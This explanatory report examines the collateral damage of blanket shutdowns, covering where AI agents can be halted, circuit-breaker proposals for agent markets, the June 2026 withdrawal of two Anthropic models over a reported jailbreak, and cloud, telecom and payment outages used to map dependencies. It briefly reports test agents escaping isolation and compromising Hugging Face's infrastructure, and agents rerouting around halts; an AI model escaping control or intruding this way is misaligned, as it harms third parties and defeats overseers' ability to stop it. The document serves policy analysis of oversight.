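# The collateral damage of blunt shutdowns, from internet blackouts to halted AI agents

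## What a blunt shutdown is and where AI agents can be halted

A blunt shutdown stops a whole service to stop one harmful use of it. Governments have cut a country's internet connection to break up protests, closed every bank to end a run on some of them, and shut stock exchanges during panics. The same idea now comes up for AI agents, which are AI models joined to programs that let them take actions such as sending messages, changing records or making payments. When an agent does harm quickly, an authority may have little time to find out exactly what to stop, so it is easier to order everything stopped. The collateral damage is the harm this does to people and activities the order was not aimed at.

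Suppose a café owner asks an agent to buy a replacement water filter for under $80, with delivery by Friday. The request goes to the agent's program, which runs on a server its maker rents from a cloud company. The program sends the request over the internet to a model provider, a company that runs an AI model and lets others use it. The model returns a line of text with an instruction to search a supplier's catalog. The program runs the search and sends the results to the model, which returns the next instruction. This repeats until the model returns an instruction to place an order. The program then places the order through the supplier's website and pays over a payment rail, a system that moves money between accounts, such as a card network or bank transfer system.

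The model's output cannot buy a filter by itself. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model issues a request, and the email is sent only if the program that holds the email account carries out that request. The program is conventional software, so whatever the model writes, someone can stop the program by revoking its password, closing its account or cutting its connection. Card networks are adding another means of control. Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with a token, a number that stands in for that of the customer's chosen card, as the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). According to Mastercard, its Agent Pay service also recognizes and authenticates the agent, which should help a bank tell the agent's purchases from the café owner's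 own.

Every service on this route is a halting point, where someone can stop the activity passing through it. If the agent starts ordering filters by the thousand and its operators fail to stop it by ordinary means, that is runaway activity. The supplier might respond with a targeted halt, which reaches only identified accounts, agents, functions or places, by blocking the café's account. Or the card network might impose a blanket halt, which applies to every user of the service, harmful or not, by refusing all payments.

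### Six places to stop a running agent

Perez counts at least six places where someone can halt a running agentic system, and concludes that halting it at only one of them does not stop the whole system. The "deployer" in the table is the person or firm that puts the agent to work.

| Site | What a halt there stops | What continues | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions that the model has already issued | Model provider |
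| Interfaces to tools and services | The program's access to a tool | The program, which may retry, switch tools or find another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | The program running there | The model, for everyone else who uses it; the program too, if someone restarts it elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The model's answers to requests | The program, with the tool requests it has already made | Model provider |
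| The chips | Access to the processors | Chips already in use, since export controls govern buying them and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment on that supply | Everything the agent has set going elsewhere | Utility or data center |

In the café's case, if the provider stops the model just after it has sent the instruction to order, the program may still place the order. If the supplier's site becomes unreachable, the program may try again or find another shop. Shutting down the program's server works until someone starts the program on a different one. No halt at any of these points takes back an order, a message or a payment that has already gone out. Perez calls this gap the "blind spot" of stopping. A halt can also leave tasks half done.

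Halting an agent at the model can affect far fewer customers than halting it at the servers, although the model provider usually controls both. The provider can refuse new output to a single account, but if the servers stop responding, every customer who relies on them loses service.

Chips and power supplies are the places to halt an agent that lie furthest from the harm, and shutting them off affects the most bystanders. Cutting the power may also destroy logs investigators would need to reconstruct events. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks and found none in force that covers the chips, the power supply or the servers on which a deployment runs. Some researchers have proposed reversing the usual default with processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorization.

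A payment rail has no row of its own because an agent reaches it through an interface. Perez lists the deployer as the usual controller of interfaces, but the service at the other end can also refuse, as one AI case shows. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, under test and supposedly isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and broke out onto the open internet. There, 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion with its own defenses, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Hugging Face did not need to know whose agents they were to stop them. The agents had been passing messages through a shared store of software components, which someone could also have closed but which is not among the six sites listed.

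### Why proposals aim at payment rails, clouds and model providers

In each of these services, a great many users depend on a few firms. Visa processed 72 billion transactions in the quarter to June 2026, and its payments volume passed $4 trillion, according to Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). That is roughly 790 million transactions and $44 billion a day. Visa has 5.2 billion cards and other payment credentials, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). The trade publication Digital Transactions (2026) reported that Mastercard's quarterly volume was $2.88 trillion.

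The same few AI companies appear repeatedly in these partnerships. OpenAI has partnered with Visa, and PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that it has also partnered with Mastercard. Anthropic and Microsoft are also Visa partners. An order to two card networks, or to three or four model providers, would therefore probably affect a large share of agents' card purchases.

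Finding a harmful agent takes time and technical access, which an official facing runaway activity may not have. The card network and the model provider are easier to identify and reach, and the official can send one of them an order without anybody knowing which agent is at fault. But a shutdown that doesn't distinguish between users affects all of them. In June 2026, for example, an order against foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone.

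Proposed powers to halt AI agents allow for narrow halts. Perez would let a public agency order compute providers, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry agents' requests to their tools to interrupt agent activity when necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. He wants each order to identify the activity and limit disruption to other users. Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The bill covers measures ranging from suspending one identified pattern of use to shutting a system down. However, a firm can carry out a narrow halt only if it can recognize the activity in its own traffic, and a legal power does not give it that ability.

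### Circuit breakers for an agent economy

Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices fall too far. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for an agent economy, in which AI agents buy, sell and make contracts for people and firms, dealing with each other or with humans. The Google DeepMind researchers worry that human-level general intelligence may first emerge from many less capable agents that trade skills and delegate tasks. Such a system would have no single machine to switch off, so they look for controls in the market where the agents deal with one another.

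The circuit breakers would work in steps. Automated monitoring tracks signs of trouble, such as a rapid rise in the frequency of transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and the rate at which new tools appear in the network. When a measure crosses its threshold, the system first responds locally, by raising transaction costs or limiting requests for particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market. The last step is to pause all non-essential agent activity across the system. Any halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis, and full operation resumes only after someone has classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

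Tomašev and colleagues add other ways to restrain agents between those two ends. An agent that spawns new agents too fast, or whose success on benchmark tasks suddenly jumps, could go into quarantine with a strict resource quota. In an emergency, the market's operators could disable whole classes of risky functions, such as tools that agents use to modify themselves, or slow all dealings between agents. Because people may react too slowly, some automated overseers might also be able to stop agents. Agents also delegate, so stopping one is of limited use unless the system has tracked the work it handed to others.

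The proposal describes a future network that differs from today's in ways that matter for collateral damage. Its market is a sandbox, separated from the open internet and the real financial system by monitored gates, and every agent in it carries an unforgeable identifier that leads back to a legal owner. These features make the gentle early steps possible, because a market can slow one agent only if it can tell that agent from the rest. Today's shopping agents use the same websites and card networks as people do. Where nobody can single them out, the early steps can't be used and only something close to the last one is left. This is an inference from the design, since no one has tested it in a real agent market. The term "non-essential" in the last step is also a problem, because the account of the circuit breakers doesn't list what counts as essential. It also gives no numerical threshold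 for any of the triggers.

### How much agents buy today

AI agents account for a very small share of e-commerce. Research that Mastercard cited in July 2026 put their share of global e-commerce at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of value, according to *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026), so the average agent purchase is about half the size of the average online purchase. Visa handled 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year and did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October that for the next four quarters agent commerce "all remains very small" beside the rest of the business. A month earlier, he had said that consumers use AI to shop but do not yet hand agents control of the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't*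 (2026).

Payment networks are building systems for AI agents ahead of demand. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in live operation in October 2026 and expected to double that number within months. It has also built a directory of agents and a scoring tool for sellers. Mastercard has launched Agent Pay in the United States and run pilots in Australia, the United Arab Emirates and Latin America. Visa expects payments between businesses, especially automatic invoice payments, to be among the first uses to become commercially significant. Hobart-Williams found forecasts for 2030 ranging from $5 trillion down to a tiny fraction of that.

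If agents make 0.4% of online purchases, stopping all online card payments would block about 249 other purchases for each agent purchase, and most of the agent purchases would be harmless too. A halt on agent payments alone would disrupt little commerce today, but much more once businesses let agents handle their invoices. The payment figures don't cover the other work that agents and models do, so they are a poor guide to the harm from a halt at a model provider, whose users may number in the hundreds of millions.

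### Stopping too little and stopping too much

A halt can go wrong by failing to stop the harm or by breaking things that were doing no harm. Perez first gives the example of an escalator at a station near Boston. In February 2026, riders walked past a man trapped at the bottom for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The escalator had a clearly marked emergency stop button. But an emergency stop can injure people on the steps, so pressing the button without cause is also dangerous.

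For AI, the available evidence is mainly about the first error. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, and settled contested cases using fixed rules and his own review. In 972 of 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Only 34 of the 241 stops were at the infrastructure layer, where a blunt shutdown would act. The 80% should be read with caution because the database collects things that went wrong and is unlikely to include halts that prevented harm. It also can't show how often halts hurt bystanders, because it isn't designed to record harm caused by stopping AI.

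A blanket halt can combine both errors. If a card network halted all payments to stop one runaway agent, and the agent's program switched to bank transfers, no cardholder could pay by card and the agent would still be buying. This example is hypothetical, but it assumes only the rerouting that Perez describes.

No one has yet paused an entire agent economy. Predictions of what such a pause would break have to rely on halts of other systems, mainly communications networks, banks, exchanges and cloud services, and on the few cases in which a company has stopped an AI service.

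## June 2026: two AI models withdrawn from every user

One of those cases began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same model with different protections. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreigners, and that night Anthropic withdrew them from everyone.

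### The order and the cutoff

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards), and Amazon had told Anthropic about it. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading AI model, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called officials, the news site Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

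Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. Eastern call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no details. The models were still running when the deadline passed. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a license to make either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. The company faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

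The cutoff reached users gradually. Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m., according to a copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) still had access at 9:01 p.m. and ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute to see when it would stop answering. It answered at 9:58. At 9:59, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived, he got an error message telling him to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, instead.

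### Why Americans lost access too

On paper, the directive ordered a targeted halt, not a general shutdown, as the digital policy site CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Blocking connections from abroad would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic had to know the nationality of each user, and even of its own employees. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect at once and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

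More time would have solved only part of the problem, because many people use a model without logging in to Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that companies' internal tools and autonomous agents also send requests through an API, which lets one program call another. If a company's agent works for both American and foreign employees, Anthropic may see only the company's account. The research firm Forrester's *Total Recall* adds that Anthropic would have had to collect citizenship details from all its customers and make sure that the firms hosting or reselling the model, and their customers, enforced the same rule.

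The penalties probably also encouraged Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone. The company risked prosecution over any foreign user it missed, but as far as is known, the order did not penalize it for cutting off Americans. A rough sort by billing address or location would have spared many users but left the company open to prosecution.

### The dispute over the evidence

Officials gave two reasons for the order, and they implied different ways for it to end. One official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), published on June 12, that another company's claim of a jailbreak had alarmed the administration. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could not do that work, but it could repair a safeguard. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, blamed the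 company, saying it had refused both to fix the jailbreak and to pull the model. He said the jailbreak was serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work.

Anthropic replied the same night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence. As it understood the method, someone had asked Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company's June 30 account added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Sacks may have been referring to this. According to Anthropic, every model it tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

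The company ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, took a view similar to the company's. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report.

One argument for a halt did not depend on this report. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety noted in *AISN #75* that Anthropic itself considered the version without safeguards too risky to release publicly. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from that version, and Anthropic conceded that it probably could not make them jailbreak-proof. The Center argued that if the safeguards were easy to break, Fable 5 could pose a foreseeable risk large enough that a government might intervene if any other technology posed it.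 A source familiar with the government's thinking, speaking to Axios, accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" about the release.

On the public evidence, Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 unlocked little or nothing that weaker models did not already offer. The Center's general worry still stands, since someone may find a worse jailbreak. But that is a weak reason for a 90-minute deadline, unless the government holds evidence it has not released. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, opposed the shutdown but was inclined to believe the people who had seen the security briefings. He objected in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the government had published no threshold, no technical finding and no way to contest the order.

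In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein judged the government's legal basis for acting plausible but the facts unclear. The Commerce Department most likely used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on a company without public notice and comment. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. It is harder to determine exactly what the government was controlling, and Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

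The control might cover the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. This reading fits the law best, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so ordinary users would be unaffected. It would instead bar many of Anthropic's foreign researchers, possibly including some of the people needed to fix the jailbreak. The control might also cover dangerous outputs, such as information for a cyberattack. The rules arguably apply to those, but a ban on all foreign access would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted, which was in dispute. Finally, the control might cover any use of the running model, but export controls have not traditionally applied to software that foreigners use remotely, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, was more critical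 than Rozenshtein and told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground".

### The return in stages

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes this as a legally required withdrawal that the provider could not fix. Anthropic therefore had to negotiate rather than make a technical repair. Its senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed a limited set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide, with access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow.

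Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognize the technique in the Amazon report. By the company's own figures, the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It targets something Anthropic could detect in its traffic, unlike users' nationality. It also causes collateral damage, though of a milder kind, by flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Perez observes that current provisions for stopping AI contain almost nothing about this kind of reopening, in stages and conditional on evidence.

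### What kept working

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, remained available throughout. How easily customers could switch to them depended on the companies through which they used Claude. GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, suspended Fable 5 throughout its coding assistant, Copilot, on June 12 and left the other Claude models in place. Amazon's cloud service revoked access to both models in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

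The withdrawal caused more disruption at GitLab, a competitor of GitHub. Users could still select Fable 5 in GitLab's agent chat but got an error if they did, according to GitLab's *2026-06-13* (2026). The failed requests kept error rates high in the services behind GitLab's agents until engineers removed the model. Users had to pick another model by hand. Requests for Fable 5 through a gateway run by the web-hosting company Netlify also failed, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

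Cosmic, which sells content-management software, automatically switched its customers' agents to Opus 4.8. In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, co-founder Spiro (2026) claims there was no downtime, but the article also advertises the product and gives no figures on how well Opus 4.8 did the agents' work. After July 1, those agents stayed on Opus 4.8 unless their owners switched them back. Automatic switching can also cause problems, and Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their promises to customers, their data-handling rules and any sector regulations before they send work to a different model.

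### What the withdrawal cost

The damage was likely to be small because the models had been public for only three days. Forrester thought substantial harm to businesses was unlikely, since most had not yet meaningfully built Fable 5 into their products. The research firm Gartner also judged that the model's short life limited the immediate impact, though neither firm measured it. The case can't show what happens when a provider withdraws a model that customers have relied on for a year, or withdraws all its models at once.

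The best measurement of what users lost comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). Yining Hua, of Harvard, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 on public GitHub projects during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. She tracked their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and whether someone merged each one within seven days.

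| Period | Share of the Fable 5 group's pull requests that named Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| First three days | 82.3% |
| Suspension | 0.9% |
| July 2 to 15, after the return | 26.9% |

During the suspension, about three quarters of the group's pull requests named Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on a standard coding test. The merge rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3), so the difference may be chance. The developers didn't slow down either, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before the release and 5.0 during the suspension.

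The result is only partly reassuring. More than nine in ten of these developers' pull requests were merged even before the release, and in a sample Hua examined, the developers had merged 95% of the changes themselves. The merge rate might not show whether a developer took longer to reach the same result or accepted slightly worse code. The comparison is also between one strong model and another that was immediately available, so it provides little evidence about the effect of losing AI help altogether.

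Anthropic may have lost business. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% two weeks later. The share of GLM, a Chinese family of models, rose from zero to 6.7%, though daily figures in the same analysis suggest it started at nearly 2%. A new GLM model came out on June 16, four days after the cutoff, so it is unclear how much of the shift the withdrawal caused. The share of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, fell from 24.5% to 22.1% over the same two weeks, although Gordon (2026) expected in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that it might benefit too.

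Nobody has counted the software flaws that stayed open because of the order, or any attacks that exploited them, but cyber-defenders have warned of harm. Security executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Sophos signed an open letter arguing that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, as Axios reported in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Nearly 150 people had signed by the time of Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They had reason to value the technology, since Krikorian reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs found by an earlier model, Mythos Preview. But he also reports that open-source projects had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them by late May. If repairs were already so far behind discoveries, two or three weeks without the newest model may have delayed few repairs.

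The evidence on agents is the most limited. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on June 27 that developers found automated work frozen mid-task when they lost access, and that companies were rushing to switch to rival models. The report doesn't name the developers or say how many tasks stopped, or whether any of the unfinished work involved payments, orders or changes to live systems.

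## Finding out what depends on a service before stopping it

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, GitLab's engineers could remove the model from their product because they knew where they had put it. Many dependencies are harder to see. A shop may buy its till software from a firm that rents a server from a cloud company, and the server may need a database the shop has never heard of. In a dependency chain like this, each service needs the next, so one failure stops them all.

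Accidental outages are the best evidence of what depends on a service, directly or through other services, because they stop it for every user at once, as a blanket halt would. The comparison is rough, because operators start repairing an outage immediately, while an ordered halt could last for weeks.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides its data centers into regions. Late on October 19, 2025, its Northern Virginia region, us-east-1, began to fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the internet addresses of one database service, DynamoDB. Programs reach the database by name, and the domain name system (DNS) turns that name into the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. Those machines change constantly, so AWS uses software to update the addresses.

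A program called the Planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in separate places so updates continue if one copy fails. Each Enactor checks only once, before it starts work, that its plan is newer than the current one.

That night one Enactor was running unusually slowly. While it worked through its list, the Planner wrote many newer plans and a faster Enactor applied one of them. The slow Enactor then reached the database's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. The faster Enactor, which was by now deleting outdated plans, deleted this one too. That removed every address for the database in that region and left the records in a state that only a person could repair.

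From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not connect to the DynamoDB database. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. If nothing else had needed DynamoDB, the outage would have ended in about three hours.

EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, needed DynamoDB. Servers that were already running kept going, but the system that manages the physical machines has to check each one every few minutes, and it couldn't do this without DynamoDB. As the checks lapsed, AWS could no longer start new servers on those machines. DynamoDB's return overloaded the management system, and new servers began starting again only at about 5:28 a.m. Many of them then had no network connection because the system that sets up connections had a backlog.

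This caused a further failure in the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers and drop any equipment that fails a health check. The checking system had started using new servers before their connections were ready, so it kept marking healthy equipment as faulty and removing it. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic removal.

| AWS service | What it does | Why it failed | Full recovery (Pacific time) |
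|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Stores data | Its addresses disappeared | 2:40 a.m. |
| Amazon Connect | Runs call centers | It needed DynamoDB, Lambda and the load balancers | 1:20 p.m. |
| EC2 | Rents out servers | Its management system needed DynamoDB | 1:50 p.m. |
| Network Load Balancer | Spreads traffic | New servers had no working connection | 2:09 p.m. |
| Lambda | Runs small programs on demand | It needed DynamoDB, then lost servers to the faulty health checks | 2:15 p.m. |
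| Redshift | Analyzes data | It needed DynamoDB and replacement servers | 4:05 a.m. the next day |

Some customers far from Virginia also lost service, because Redshift looked up all users' groups through a login service in Northern Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region who logged in through that service could not run queries. AWS called this a defect in Redshift. Customers whose user accounts were stored in Redshift itself were unaffected.

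AWS's support center switched to its backup in another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate customers because a system that supplies account details was returning invalid responses. AWS had designed the center to bypass that system if a request to it failed, but not if it returned an invalid response.

### The Rogers outage of July 2022

Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, caused its own outage during a network upgrade. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), commissioned by the Canadian regulator, found that staff had deleted a filter at 4:43 a.m. on July 8 while tidying up router settings. Without the filter, a flood of routing information crashed the routers at the core of the network within minutes. Rogers' mobile and fixed-line services shared that core, and more than 12 million customers lost service. Rogers did not fully restore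 service until 7 a.m. the next day.

Debit payments failed across the country. Interac, which runs Canada's debit network and the e-Transfer money transfer service, normally handled nearly 25 million transactions on a day like that. Both services had backup networks with separate circuits, but the Rogers failure took them down anyway (Interac, 2023). According to Central 1's incident notice *Alert!*, the e-Transfer outage began at 4:45 a.m., two minutes after the deletion, and ended at 5:24 a.m. the next day. Interac finished adding a second telecoms carrier in June 2023.

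During the Rogers outage, many customers couldn't make emergency calls to 9-1-1. Rogers' radio towers were still on, so most phones stayed connected to them even though they couldn't pass on the call. If the signal had vanished, the phones could have looked for another company's network. Some calls got through on older 2G and 3G equipment, and some newer phones switched networks by themselves. Stopping part of a service can therefore be worse than stopping all of it, if the part still running keeps users from reaching an alternative.

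Rogers' engineers also needed the network in order to repair it. Their remote access to equipment ran over the failed core, and they relied on Rogers phones to talk to each other. The company had to send people to the sites and give staff SIM cards from competitors. Staff took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they had made several changes that night and didn't know which one to reverse.

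### A payment rail and its backup

T2 is the system through which banks in the euro area pay each other. In 2025 it settled an average of about 431,000 euro payments a day, worth €1.9 trillion, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*. On February 27 of that year, T2 was down for about ten hours and T2S, a related system for settling securities trades, for about eight. The T2 failure also partly disrupted a third system, for instant payments, for an hour.

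The European Central Bank (ECB) had planned for broken hardware. In TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025), an official said the equipment had multiple backups and the bank was still working out why they had not taken over. According to the ECB's annual report, a storage component and the mechanism that should have replaced it failed together, which the manufacturer had never seen before. The bank also had a second site, but technicians at first suspected a database fault and delayed the move there to run checks. Service resumed after 6 p.m.

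The outage delayed salary and welfare payments for thousands of people, according to The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week*. Emergency arrangements in T2 kept critical payments moving, but with both T2 and T2S down, banks had trouble moving collateral, the assets they pledge for credit. A plan that covers the loss of either system alone may not work when both stop.

### The London cloud outage of October 2026

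Google's cloud region in London has several zones, so customers can move their work if one fails. At 6:53 a.m. on October 20, 2026, a data center serving one zone lost its outside power. The backup generators did not start because the control system misread a voltage signal, as the German trade site Speicherguide reported in *Google Cloud* (2026).

As work moved out of the failed zone, the rest of the region slowed down and produced more errors, according to Google Cloud's incident report (2026). The main disruption lasted just over six hours. Google Cloud's status page, *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026), listed 38 affected services. It advised customers to move to another zone or region if they could, although earlier moves had already strained the zones that still worked.

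The digital bank Revolut reported problems with card payments and cash withdrawals, according to KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*. Inside IT's *Grossausfall bei Google Cloud* (2026) reported that bank customers in Switzerland were also affected.

Some services that have trouble during an outage don't depend on the failed one. ING Germany had problems with its website and app the same day but saw no sign of a link to an outside supplier. Users also reported trouble with Royal Mail, which said letters and parcels were unaffected. Anyone who uses outage reports to map dependencies needs to confirm each suspected link with the firm.

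### How to map the dependencies

These failures suggest five steps for someone who may have to halt a cloud service, payment rail or model provider. Applying them to AI agents is an inference, because the outages above affected other kinds of service.

1. List the direct users. The operator can start with its billing records and traffic logs, and ask large customers what they use the service for. A single account at a model provider may belong to a reseller with thousands of customers, so the operator has to ask resellers for their lists as well.

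2. Trace the users' suppliers, and then those firms' own suppliers. The cloud company Nebius lost servers in March 2026 because its power supplier's planned maintenance went beyond the announced limits, according to Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis*. A Nebius customer would have had to look two steps back to see that risk. Financial authorities' lists of critical suppliers can help here.

3. Look for shared login, naming and monitoring services. They are easy to overlook because almost everything uses them. AWS (2021) disclosed after an earlier outage that one internal network hosted its monitoring, internal naming and authorization services. In July 2024, a fault in one internal part of a data-streaming service disrupted logging and at least six other services, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia*. Whoever orders a halt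 should make sure it won't shut off the monitoring that would show whether the halt is working.

4. Check that each backup rests on something different. Interac had separate circuits, but that did not help when Rogers failed. Similarly, a firm might arrange for its agents to switch to a second model provider and then find that both models run in the same cloud. The people carrying out the halt also need phones, logins and access to equipment that will still work during it.

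5. Stop a small part on purpose. Xona Partners recommend that telecoms operators simulate and practice failures. The test should take place at a quiet time, with users who have agreed to it and a quick way to undo it. One safe test doesn't prove that the next will be safe. Rogers had rated its seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but its risk software lowered the rating to low after the early phases went well, so nobody had to test the fatal change in a laboratory.

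### A clinic, a pharmacy and a delivery agent

In this invented example, runaway agents are using thousands of accounts at a company that handles logins for other firms' software. An official considers shutting down the login company from noon until the next morning. Nearby are a clinic, a pharmacy and a delivery firm whose AI agent assigns parcels to drivers. Their software runs on three different clouds. Their supplier lists share no names, and none includes the login company.

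The official's staff then ask the three software makers about their own suppliers. All three buy their logins from the company. People and agents who are already logged in can continue for a while, so the businesses would stop at different times.

| User | How long a login lasts | Latest time it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy staff | 15 minutes | 12:15 p.m. |
| Delivery agent | 1 hour | 1 p.m. |
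| Clinic doctors, logged in at 8 a.m. | 8 hours | 4 p.m. |

The clinic sends the pharmacy 12 prescriptions an hour. Between 12:15 and 4 p.m. it would send 45 that nobody at the pharmacy could open, and the doctors might not notice because their own screens would still work. The pharmacy keeps a copy of its system on another cloud, but staff log in to the copy through the same company. Paper prescriptions would be a real backup for the clinic if the pharmacy could accept them, though patients would have to collect their medicine themselves.

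A half-hour test at one pharmacy counter would reveal the pharmacy's problem. It could easily miss the other two, because the delivery agent and the doctors could still be logged in when the test ended. To find those, the testers would have to keep the login service off for more than eight hours or cancel existing logins at the start. A similar delay occurred in the Amazon outage, when some Redshift machines ran into trouble as their credentials expired, and the machines couldn't be replaced because new servers weren't starting.

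### What a map leaves out

A dependency map doesn't show how much extra work each service can take. On paper, the other London zones did not depend on the one that lost power, but they had errors when its work shifted to them. A halt at one model provider could similarly overload its competitors if many agents switched to them at once. A map made before the Amazon outage would probably also have missed Redshift's link to Virginia, because AWS regarded that link as a defect.

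Dependency maps also go out of date. According to PYMNTS's *Europe's Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* (2026), T2 failed twice more within about a week in the summer of 2026, reportedly because of a software update. AI agents are likely to make this worse. An agent looking for the cheapest water filter may buy from a shop it has never used, and last month's logs won't include that shop. The operator of such an agent may have to record which tools and suppliers it is using at the moment of the halt.

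The public record is incomplete as well. AWS promises a public summary only for failures with a broad and significant impact, so it may never publish one about a small service that matters greatly to one hospital. Basic figures can be missing even after a famous outage. Rogers had no count of the 9-1-1 calls that failed on its fixed lines, and the published review redacts the share of mobile emergency calls that got through.

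## Supervising the cloud and technology firms that finance relies on

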